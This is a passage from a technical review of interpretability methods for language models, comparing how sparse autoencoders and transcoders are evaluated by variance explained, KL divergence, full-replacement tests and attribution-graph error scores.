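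KL divergence isn't proportional to the size of an error either. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually lengthened an error, KL divergence typically stayed almost flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line. Shrinking an error that is already on this plateau improves variance explained but barely changes the output. The plateau seems to be specific to real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features and found no plateau around them, even when the artificial activations matched some of the statistics and geometry of the features in real ones.

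### Is part of the error harmless?

If one part of an SAE's error did all the damage, researchers could measure that part and ignore the rest. Engels and colleagues found a natural way to split the error in two. They ran 300 texts through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the SAE's error from the true activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

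Some of the error should be linearly predictable from $x$. If a dictionary has no feature for some direction, the activation's entire component along that direction ends up in the error, and that component is a linear function of $x$. Errors in deciding which features should be active would mostly fall into $e_{\text{nonlinear}}$.

$B$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on held-out activations, depending on the SAE. A separate linear fit predicted the error's squared length even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether $B$ merely undoes this shrinkage. If it did, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

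At the middle layers, with L0 fixed, wider dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as a share of the activations' variance. Suppose a dictionary leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and $B$ predicts half of that, so the linear and nonlinear parts are 12.5% each. If a wider dictionary leaves 20% unexplained, the nonlinear part is still about 12.5% and the linear part has fallen to about 7.5%. Wider SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as narrower ones.

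The nonlinear part of the error is harder to explain by adding features. Engels and colleagues took one Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful algorithm cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The abstract of the published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, also postulates an "introduced error", which suggests that some of the error comes from the SAE itself rather than from features it has yet to learn.

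Both parts of the error increased the loss. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the loss increase went away. Each part accounted for a share of the increase roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have accounted for slightly more.

This supports using variance explained to compare SAEs that were all trained to reduce squared error, as these were. A smaller error generally meant a smaller increase in loss, and the increase was roughly proportional to the size of the error, even though the two parts of the error differ in other ways. The large disagreements appear when researchers compare dictionaries trained for different objectives.

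### Training on the network's output

The obvious response to the two-number example is to train the dictionary on what the network does with the reconstruction. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training. They spliced the SAE into GPT-2 small, kept the network's own weights fixed, and replaced the squared error in the SAE's training loss with the KL divergence at the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

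They saw a danger in this, because the spliced network might reach the right predictions by different steps. A new feature could, for example, exploit a transformation in a later layer that the original network uses for another purpose. They therefore also trained a version with a penalty on the squared error at the later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{x}^{k} - x^{k}\|^2$$

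Here the SAE is at layer $\ell$ of a network with $L$ layers, $x^k$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^k$ is the activation there after splicing. Neither version penalizes reconstruction error at layer $\ell$.

At the same L0, both versions increased the loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE did. Braun and colleagues also picked out three SAEs for layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts. The last column of the table gives the average length of the reconstruction as a share of the true activation's length, leaving out the first token:

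| Trained on | Active features (L0) | Loss increase | Length of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 0.145 | 92% |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 0.144 | 31% |
| Output KL and later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 56% |

The SAE trained only on the output needs fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one for the same loss, but its reconstructions are less than a third of the right length. This has little effect on the loss because the network rescales the residual stream, which cancels most of the effect of a wrong length. The wrong length still adds to the squared error, though. Even a reconstruction that pointed in exactly the right direction would, at 31% of the right length, have an error of $0.69^2$, or 48% of the activation's squared length. The directions were also less accurate. Correcting the lengths greatly improved the variance explained for the end-to-end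 SAEs, but the ordinary SAE still did best at the layer it was trained on.

More worryingly, splicing in the SAE trained only on the output moved activations at every later layer much further from the original ones than the ordinary SAE did, even though the loss was the same. Braun and colleagues read this as a sign that the computation was taking a different path. The output-trained SAE's features also changed a lot when they repeated the training from a different random start, so many sets of features seem to give the right output. With the penalty on later layers, the errors in those layers were very close to the ordinary SAE's, and two training runs found similar features.

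Lee and Heimersheim found that training on the output puts these SAEs' larger errors in directions that have little effect on the output, up to a certain distance. When they moved a layer 6 activation in the direction of an end-to-end SAE's error, the output changed very little until the move was about 50 long, and then it changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Lee and Heimersheim also tested whether end-to-end features are more important to the network, by adding single features to activations. The features of the SAE trained only on the output had less effect than those of an ordinary SAE with a similar L0. This is evidence against the idea that output training finds the network's most important features, although they caution that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison.

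End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of that extra work is unnecessary. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual, and then used a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{current squared error}}{\text{current KL divergence}}$$

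Resetting $\alpha$ on every batch keeps the two terms equally large, which would be hard with a fixed $\alpha$ because their ratio varied between 50 and 1,000. This short final stage of training cut the loss increase by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20.

This improvement matters for the choice of measure because small changes produced most of it. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement from a rank-2 adjustment, which can alter a weight matrix along only two directions. Adding a small linear correction after a finished SAE gave about 60% of the improvement. Combining these fixes gave less than the sum of their separate gains, so they probably all repaired the same simple fault. A sizeable part of the loss increase from an ordinary SAE therefore has little to do with missing features, and a researcher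 can remove it without learning anything new about the network.

Karvonen also tried finishing on KL divergence alone. The loss on new text was virtually the same as with the mixture, but the squared error was much worse. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout also had about the same loss as the others, but they scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, such as whether changing a few features can alter one fact about a city without altering others. Karvonen points out that those tests favour neatly separated features, so a low score might reflect a network whose real features are less neatly separated. In that case the low scores wouldn't count against the end-to-end features, but so far this is only a possibility.

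### Pruned neurons with a better KL and a worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the sharpest disagreement so far when they compared transcoders with the network's own neurons in October 2026. They use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to measure reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder matches the MLP's output. They use KL divergence to measure replacement, which is how closely the network's predictions match the original's when the substitutes are in place. Researchers have tended to treat an improvement in one as an improvement in the other.

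To make the neurons as sparse as transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the $k$ most active neurons on each token, with $k$ from 32 to 128. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B, their main test case, has 10,240 neurons, so with $k = 64$ more than 99% of them are off. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and writes to the residual stream in the direction $d_i$, the pruned output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i d_i$$

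On Gemma 3 4B this works badly. The KL divergence is high and the FVU is above 1, worse than a constant average. They suspect that this has to do with an extra rescaling step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. They then trained one matrix and one offset per layer to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y} = W y + b = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,(W d_i) + b$$

The right-hand side shows that the correction only changes the direction in which each remaining neuron writes. It doesn't bring back any other neurons, so the result is still a sum of $k$ contributions and a constant.

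With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while the FVU stayed substantially higher. The same pattern held for other models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a second matrix that acts directly on the MLP's input, like the one in a skip transcoder. This greatly reduced the FVU, to below that of the transcoders, but didn't improve the KL divergence.

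Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves only the reconstruction and is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But their comparison has an important weakness, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence and applied it only to the neurons. Karvonen had already shown that brief KL training can remove up to half of an SAE's loss increase, and that a small linear correction gets most of that benefit. Some of the neurons' lead may therefore come from the KL training. Training the same correction on the transcoders' output would show how much.

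Shabalin and Piotrowski also have evidence that doesn't depend on the correction. The Jacobian of an MLP is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They computed it for the original MLP and for its substitutes. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original's. Some transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both their input and output weights, and these features alone reached the same 0.3. All the other features together reached about 0.05. In the later layers, pruned neurons with no correction did at least as well as the full transcoder.

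The Jacobian test gives a third ranking, with the uncorrected neurons level with or ahead of the transcoders, though they are far behind on FVU and KL divergence. This is partly because cosine similarity ignores scale, so an output that is far too large or small can still respond to its input in the right way. The test also covers only very small changes to the input. It supports the view that most transcoder features don't follow the MLP's computation closely, but it can't show that they capture nothing the network uses.

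One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own results shows what the better reconstruction may capture. They searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for units that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, they chose the best unit and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and practically never for neurons. Because each phrase is rare, a feature for it can be readable and accurate and still have almost no effect on a KL divergence averaged over web text. It would therefore be safer to conclude that the better reconstruction is irrelevant to average predictions than that it is irrelevant to behaviour, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network really represents the finer features that transcoders find.

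### The argument over the headline number

The best argument for downstream loss is that an explanation of a network should account for what the network does. A dictionary that uses hundreds of features for a direction with no effect on the output is a poor explanation, however much variance it captures. Braun and colleagues considered the usual objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it, and replied that researchers should optimise this one directly because their goal is to explain more of the network's performance. But they also doubted that matching the output was enough, so they added a penalty on later layers, and their results justified the doubt.

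Variance explained can also improve for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that at a fixed sparsity, variance explained in the middle of the residual stream can rise with the size of the network even as the SAEs preserve the network's behaviour less well. It attributes this to the growing variance of the activations. For example, an error of 5 on activations with a variance of 10 leaves 50% unexplained, while an error of 20 on activations with a variance of 100 leaves only 20%, although the error is four times as large. The log recommends using loss-based measures as the main test and calls reconstruction alone "not a reliable acceptance test". The study is small and doesn't claim a general scaling law, but the mechanism is plausible.

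The first argument for variance explained is that training on squared error takes less computation than training on KL divergence. A researcher can save a network's activations once, stop the network at the layer of interest, and train many dictionaries on the same data. KL training requires running the rest of the network at every step. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, this could multiply the computation spent on running the network by up to 48. Measuring a finished dictionary's downstream loss takes much less computation than training on that loss, so this argument is a better reason to train on squared error than to report variance explained.

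A stronger reason is that variance explained measures how closely the replacement matches the network's internal states, and claims about mechanisms are claims about those states. If a paper says that a feature for Texas is active halfway through the network, it matters whether the reconstruction at that point resembles the network's actual state. A low loss doesn't show that it does, since Braun and colleagues got the same loss from reconstructions at 92% and 31% of the right length.

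Downstream loss can also understate the damage because many tokens are easy to predict. The second half of a long word often follows from the first, so the model may predict it correctly even from a badly damaged activation. Suppose 90% of tokens are this easy, and a reconstruction leaves their loss unchanged but raises the loss on the other 10% by 0.5. The average increase is 0.05, which looks small, but the harder tokens may be exactly the ones that a study of reasoning or factual recall is about. Variance explained would still reflect damage to the activations on the easy tokens. But it is also an average, so a feature that is active on one token in a million will barely affect either measure.

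Some of the confusion comes from loose wording. Paulo and colleagues describe a trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability, but they plot interpretability against the increase in loss. This may make little difference in their experiments, but calling both variance explained and loss increase "reconstruction" would hide the main finding of the comparison between corrected neurons and transcoders.

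A reader can judge a dictionary much better with both the variance explained where the dictionary sits and the KL divergence from splicing it in, measured on the same text and with the same number of active features. KL divergence is preferable to the loss increase because it is never negative, so changes on different tokens can't cancel out. In the two-number example, the variance explained and KL divergence are 99% and 0.37 for the dictionary that keeps $u$, and 1% and 0 for the one that keeps $v$. From either pair, a reader could see that variance is an unreliable guide to that network.

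High variance explained with a high KL divergence suggests that the dictionary has missed something small that the network relies on. Low variance explained with a low KL divergence is harder to interpret. The dictionary may have left out variation that the network doesn't use, which is desirable. It may also have got the lengths wrong in a way that the network's rescaling corrects, or its reconstruction may produce the same output through a different computation. The reconstruction error at later layers helps to distinguish these explanations. If the missing variation is unused, the later activations should move back towards the original ones wherever the network's computation depends on them. Braun and colleagues trained an SAE only on the network's output, and the activations it produced stayed far from the original ones at every later layer, even though it matched the ordinary SAE's loss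 with less than half as many active features.

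## What is lost when every layer is replaced, and what do error nodes hide?

Most of the figures so far come from replacing only one layer. To trace a computation from the prompt to the answer, researchers need to replace every MLP, which degrades the network's output much more. They can correct this by adding back what the replacements miss, but then part of the network's computation is in error terms that nobody can interpret.

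### How errors compound

Researchers usually train transcoders on activations from the original network, so a transcoder learns to handle inputs that contain no errors from other transcoders. In a full replacement model, only the first transcoder gets such inputs, and every later one receives a residual stream that contains the errors of the transcoders before it.

Leaving attention aside, let $x_\ell$ be the vector that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads in the original network, $x'_\ell$ the corresponding vector in the replacement model, and $\delta_\ell = x'_\ell - x_\ell$ the accumulated error. One layer later, the error is

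$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \big[\text{TC}_\ell(x'_\ell) - \text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell)\big] + \big[\text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell) - \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)\big]$$

The old error $\delta_\ell$ stays in the stream because each layer only adds to what is already there. The left-hand bracket is the transcoder's response to the old error, and the right-hand bracket is the new error the transcoder would make even on a correct input. Reconstruction error measures only the right-hand bracket.

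The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLPs. Suppose each transcoder adds a new error of length 1. If these errors point in unrelated directions and the transcoders don't respond to them, their combined length is about 4. If they all point the same way, the combined length is 17. If each transcoder also enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the combined length is about 41. A transcoder can also cancel part of the error it receives, so the total could be lower than any of these.

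If an error in the residual stream activates the wrong CLT feature at layer 3, that feature spreads the mistake further by writing to the MLP outputs of all the later layers. Attention can also add to the error, because the full replacement model recomputes its attention patterns from the damaged stream and may bring in information from the wrong tokens.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured the build-up in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its image network has 12 layers and treats patches of the image as tokens. Their CLT explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. They then replaced more and more of the MLPs, starting from the end, and measured how often the network classified images from 100 categories correctly:

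| MLPs replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.42% |
| Last two | 80.58% |
| Last five | 80.44% |
| Last nine | 75.36% |
| All twelve | 68.90% |

Replacing the first three layers caused a further drop of 6.5 percentage points. On a different set of images, for which Chatzoudis and colleagues report results layer by layer, the earliest layers were among the easiest to reconstruct. The errors made there are small, but they pass through the rest of the network.

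Accuracy fell much less with a better dictionary. For a version of CLIP that divides the image into smaller patches, the CLT left 5.5% of the variance unexplained instead of 10%, and replacing every layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 11.5. But accuracy, like loss, can understate how much a replacement changes the model, because corrected mistakes offset new ones. Replacing layers can even raise accuracy slightly, as it did with the last two layers.

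The number of tokens replaced also matters. CLIP's final classification depends on one extra token that gathers information about the whole image. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs at that token only, accuracy was 80.86%, with no loss. Every other token still had its true activations, and attention could pass information from them to the extra token.

### Three ways to test the same transcoders

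Anyone who replaces all the MLPs at once has to decide what each transcoder should read. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compare three protocols:

- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP, leave the others as they are, and average the results over layers.
- **Clean-input:** replace every MLP, but give each transcoder the residual stream that the original network has at that layer.
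- **Error-propagating:** replace every MLP, and let each transcoder read the replacement model's own residual stream.

Under the clean-input protocol, the transcoders' errors still add up in the output, but no transcoder's input contains another's errors. This removes the left-hand bracket in the equation above. Transcoders that copied every MLP perfectly would do equally well under all three protocols.

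Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which has a next-token loss of 2.71. They trained transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features to minimise the KL divergence at the output, rather than the squared error at each layer. Some of the transcoders trained under one protocol and some under another, and Bushnaq and colleagues then tested them all under all three. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders:

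| Protocol in training | Protocol in testing | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9–3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6–2.2 |
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four replaced | 0.56–0.99 |

Changing the protocol made the damage 3 to 20 times worse, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) showed the same pattern. Increasing the network's loss by 2.9 more than doubles it.

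As expected, transcoders trained on clean inputs fail on damaged ones. More surprisingly, transcoders trained on damaged inputs do worse on clean ones, although a good copy of an MLP should do at least as well when its input is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the later transcoders had learned to compensate for the particular errors of the earlier ones. When the test removes those errors, the same corrections make the output less accurate.

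The transcoders trained one layer at a time could not learn such corrections, and they held up best. Four separate increases of 0.13 to 0.19 would total between 0.52 and 0.76, and replacing all four layers together produced an increase of 0.56 to 0.99. So in this small network, adding up the layers' separate effects roughly accounts for most of the damage. Errors have more chances to interact in a network with many more layers.

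All the transcoders in this comparison trained on the network's output, whereas most published transcoders, including the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, train on squared error at each layer. These results therefore don't show that ordinary transcoders would get 20 times worse. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their own method, which splits up the network's weights instead of training substitutes for its layers. It increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every protocol, so it was far more stable than the transcoders, but the best transcoders beat it under the protocol they had trained for.

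A reported loss increase should therefore come with a description of how it was measured. Paulo and colleagues reported increases of 0.43% to 1.6% in single-layer tests, so their figures can't be compared with the accuracy that CLIP lost when its replaced layers fed into one another.

### An 11.5% error and a 50% match

The two results given earlier for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features and an average of 88 active per token, also come from tests that feed it different inputs:

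| Measure | What the CLT reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers | The original network's activations | About 11.5% |
| Prompts on which the most likely next token stays the same | The replacement model's own activations | 50% |

The 50% comes from a test in which errors propagated and attention ran as normal. Ameisen and colleagues randomly sampled short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. They dropped passages that the original network got wrong or was more than 80% confident about.

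This selection makes it hard to say what the match would be on ordinary text. Including very confident predictions would probably have raised the figure, since small errors rarely overturn them. Including prompts that the original network gets wrong would probably have lowered it, since several tokens often have similar probabilities there and a small error can change which is highest. The measure is also coarse, because it counts a failure when two leading tokens move from 45% and 40% to 40% and 45%, but a success when the top token falls from 79% to 30% and remains the most likely.

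*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher match. The researchers used per-layer transcoders for every MLP in four Qwen3 models to study how language models store, update and use memories of earlier conversations. Their replacement models agreed with the originals on 97.3% or 98.7% of prompts, depending on the model, with KL divergences between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

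Their prompts were much narrower than passages from the Pile. They used 50 for each of three memory operations, or 150 per model, so 98.7% is 148 matches and 97.3% is 146. Each prompt stops partway through a piece of structured text, where the answer should begin. For one operation, the instructions allow only four answers: add, update, delete or none.

Mao and colleagues also do not say whether they left out the error terms or froze attention when they measured the match. For the rest of their study they used a local replacement model, which includes the error terms and so must match the original apart from rounding. They ran everything in a 16-bit number format, so rounding could plausibly cause a handful of mismatches and a tiny KL divergence even with the error terms included.

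In a joint replication by several research groups, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe a GPT-2 replacement model with no error terms. Its KL divergence was 0.33, more than a hundred times any of the Qwen3 figures. The networks and texts differ, but a gap that large suggests the tests may also have replaced different things.

Mao and colleagues found no sign of certain circuits in the smallest Qwen3 model, and they cite the replacement model's 98.7% match to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument works only if they left the errors out when they measured the match, because with the errors included, even useless transcoders would have produced a high match.

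### Building a local replacement model

For attribution graphs, researchers avoid compounding errors by using a local replacement model, which they build afresh for each prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, set out the construction especially clearly. They applied it to an image generator, but the steps are the same for a language model. The researcher runs the original network once, records its internal values, and then makes three substitutions:

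1. **Freeze normalisation.** Wherever the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, use the recorded divisor.
2. **Freeze attention.** Use the recorded attention patterns, so that each token draws on the others in fixed proportions.
3. **Replace each MLP and add its error back.** Use the transcoder's output plus the recorded difference between the MLP and the transcoder.

With $\varepsilon_\ell$ for the recorded error at layer $\ell$, the last step gives

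$$\varepsilon_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - \text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad \text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell) + \varepsilon_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$$

The output of the first replaced layer is therefore exactly right. This gives the next layer a correct input, so its output is exactly right too, and the same holds for every later layer.

The second equation holds for any transcoder, even one that always outputs zero. In that case, the recorded error is the entire MLP output, and the local replacement model still produces "Austin" with exactly the same probability as the original model, although its graph contains no features. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder has learned anything.

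The transcoder's quality starts to affect the local model's output when the input changes. Take an MLP that multiplies a number by 3 and a transcoder that copies it. For an input of 2, the MLP outputs 6 and the transcoder outputs 2, so the local model adds a recorded error of 4 to get the correct 6. If the input rises to 3, the MLP outputs 9, but the local model outputs only 7 because it still adds 4. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and gets worse further away. Their perturbation tests measure how quickly the local model becomes less accurate.

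### What an error node is

An attribution graph has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the errors, and the most likely next tokens. Each arrow gives the direct contribution of one node to another. If feature $j$ has encoder vector $e_j$ and reads the same token's residual stream at a later layer, the error at layer $\ell$ contributes

$$\varepsilon_\ell \cdot e_j$$

to its input. This has the same form as the contribution of a feature, so researchers can measure exactly how much an error matters to whatever comes after it.

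Researchers can't trace an attribution graph back past an error node. In the local replacement model, the error is a recorded constant, so no arrows lead into it. In the original network, the error depends on the tokens and on everything that earlier layers have computed, because the MLP's output does. The graph leaves out all of that dependence. Error nodes also have no label, since an error is whatever the features failed to capture, and it may combine many unrelated things.

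Suppose the dictionary for Haiku had no feature for Texas. The MLP outputs would still contain the information about Texas, so it would end up in the error nodes. The graph would then show arrows from error nodes to "Austin", with nothing connecting those error nodes to "Dallas". A reader could see that something important was missing but could not tell what it was.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to describe how much of a graph consists of errors. Both start by taking the size of every arrow, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and rescaling the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the arrows along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths that lead there. If $A$ is the table of rescaled arrows, the table of influences is

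$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers paths with one arrow, $A^2$ those with two, and so on.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the tokens. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so the score equals the total influence of the tokens.

The completeness score asks a more lenient question about each node separately, namely how much of its direct input comes from features or tokens rather than errors. It averages the answers, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. With $I_t$ for the influence of node $t$ and $r_t$ for the share of its input that comes from errors,

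$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - r_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The sum covers only nodes that have inputs. If the graph has a single output, that output has a weight of 1.

Consider a graph with one output and two features, F1 and F2. The output draws 0.6 of its input from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from an error. Half of F1's input comes from errors and half from tokens. For F2, one fifth comes from errors and the rest from tokens. The replacement score is

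$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.54$$

For completeness, the calculation is:

| Node | Influence | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| F2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.9 | | 1.44 |

This gives $1.44 / 1.9$, or 0.76, so the same graph looks about three-quarters complete by one score but only a little over half explained by the other.

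The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. If every node draws 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.64 if every path has two arrows and 0.41 if every path has four, because each arrow loses a fifth of what remains.

This helps to explain the scores that Ameisen and colleagues published for one example graph. The prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone":

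| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete, but the CLT has a much higher replacement score. CLTs usually give shorter paths, so there are fewer steps at which an error can enter. These four numbers come from a single prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also plot averages over 260 prompts. In those averages, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest improvement. Adding more features also helped, with diminishing returns.

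Ignoring the signs of the arrows can make an error look less important than it is. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −5 to an output and an error contributes +1. The features cancel, so the net effect comes entirely from the error. But in both scores, the error counts as only one eleventh of the output's input.

### Pruning removes more of the explanation

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by influence, keep the smallest set that accounts for about 80% of the total, and then prune the arrows in a similar way. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the arrows.

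When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. The results for one prompt, in which the network completes the acronym of an invented security group, show how much a reader gives up for a simpler graph:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in published papers are simpler still, because researchers merge similar features into groups and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. In a diagram for an addition problem, for example, they may omit the features that detect a maths problem, although the network needs them to get the answer. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so a completeness score printed beside one would describe the larger graph behind it.

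Pruning has some advantages over training a very sparse dictionary. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues found that they got the best graphs of a given size by starting with dictionaries that had roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning.

The replication also shows that better reconstructions don't always give better graphs. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction errors than ordinary per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 but generally no better replacement scores. Their extra linear map passes on everything in its input, including the errors of earlier layers. All of this helps lower reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features helps raise the replacement score.

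Training on the network's output, which the researchers hoped would make error nodes less important, was no more successful. A short extra stage of this training reduced the KL divergence of a full GPT-2 replacement model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of unexplained variance barely changed and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers dropped the idea, although they think a different balance between the two training goals might work better.

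### When the errors take over

An average score is a poor guide to how well a replacement model handles an unusual prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for a malicious office macro that searches for passwords, in which the key words have scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. Features related to refusal appear in the graph just before the reply begins, but nobody can trace what activated them.

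They point out that this is to be expected, because the CLT had seen little text of this kind in training. The failure is still awkward, because researchers would particularly like to know how a network recognises a disguised request, and the disguise makes the dictionary fail. The problem extends beyond strange prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes were too common for them to trace the important circuits.

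In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues tested whether the errors are mostly noise and the features contain everything the network needs for a task. They used SAEs rather than transcoders. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement. After "The keys that the guard holds", the network has to predict a plural verb to agree with "keys", even though "guard" is closer.

One study compared pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects. For each feature and error node, it estimated how far the network's preference between singular and plural verbs would shift if that node took the value it has in the other sentence. Some error nodes had large estimated effects. Swapping in an error from a plural sentence can only push the network towards a plural verb if the error carries information about the subject, so this is good evidence that some errors are more than noise.

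Marks and colleagues also measured what happens without the errors. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the network's preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the whole network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every node set to its average value. A circuit that does as well as the whole network scores 1. Removing the errors of the SAEs on the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those of the SAEs on MLP and attention outputs did much less harm. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, so an error there can contain far more of what the network needs.

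The drop in faithfulness is weaker evidence than the swaps. Removing errors at many layers also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and it might fail for that reason alone. The faithfulness ratio can also be unstable. If the margin in favor of the correct verb is 0.5 for the whole network, 0.4 for the empty circuit and 0.8 for the circuit being tested, the faithfulness is 4, and a few such sentences can distort an average.

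Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts part of an SAE's error. Random noise would not be predictable, so this result, like the swaps, suggests that the error is not purely noise. But neither result shows what a particular error node contains. If a graph has a large error node on the path to the answer, it supports a claim about the other paths but leaves open whether the main mechanism runs through the error.

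### What the graph leaves out without an error node

Error nodes at least show where something is missing, but the graph has no equivalent for what is lost by freezing attention. The local replacement model takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. In the graph, the feature that most supports "B" is active on tokens following "(b)". That is true, but it doesn't explain how the network knew that 1945 was correct.

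Three features seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and experiments on Haiku showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers guess that the features help the final token attend to the right option. If so, the network makes its choice in the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. They stress that this account involves a good deal of conjecture.

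The same thing happens with much simpler behaviour. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". Researchers have known for years that small transformers do this with an attention head that attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies it. The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this case, their method could be considered a step backwards.

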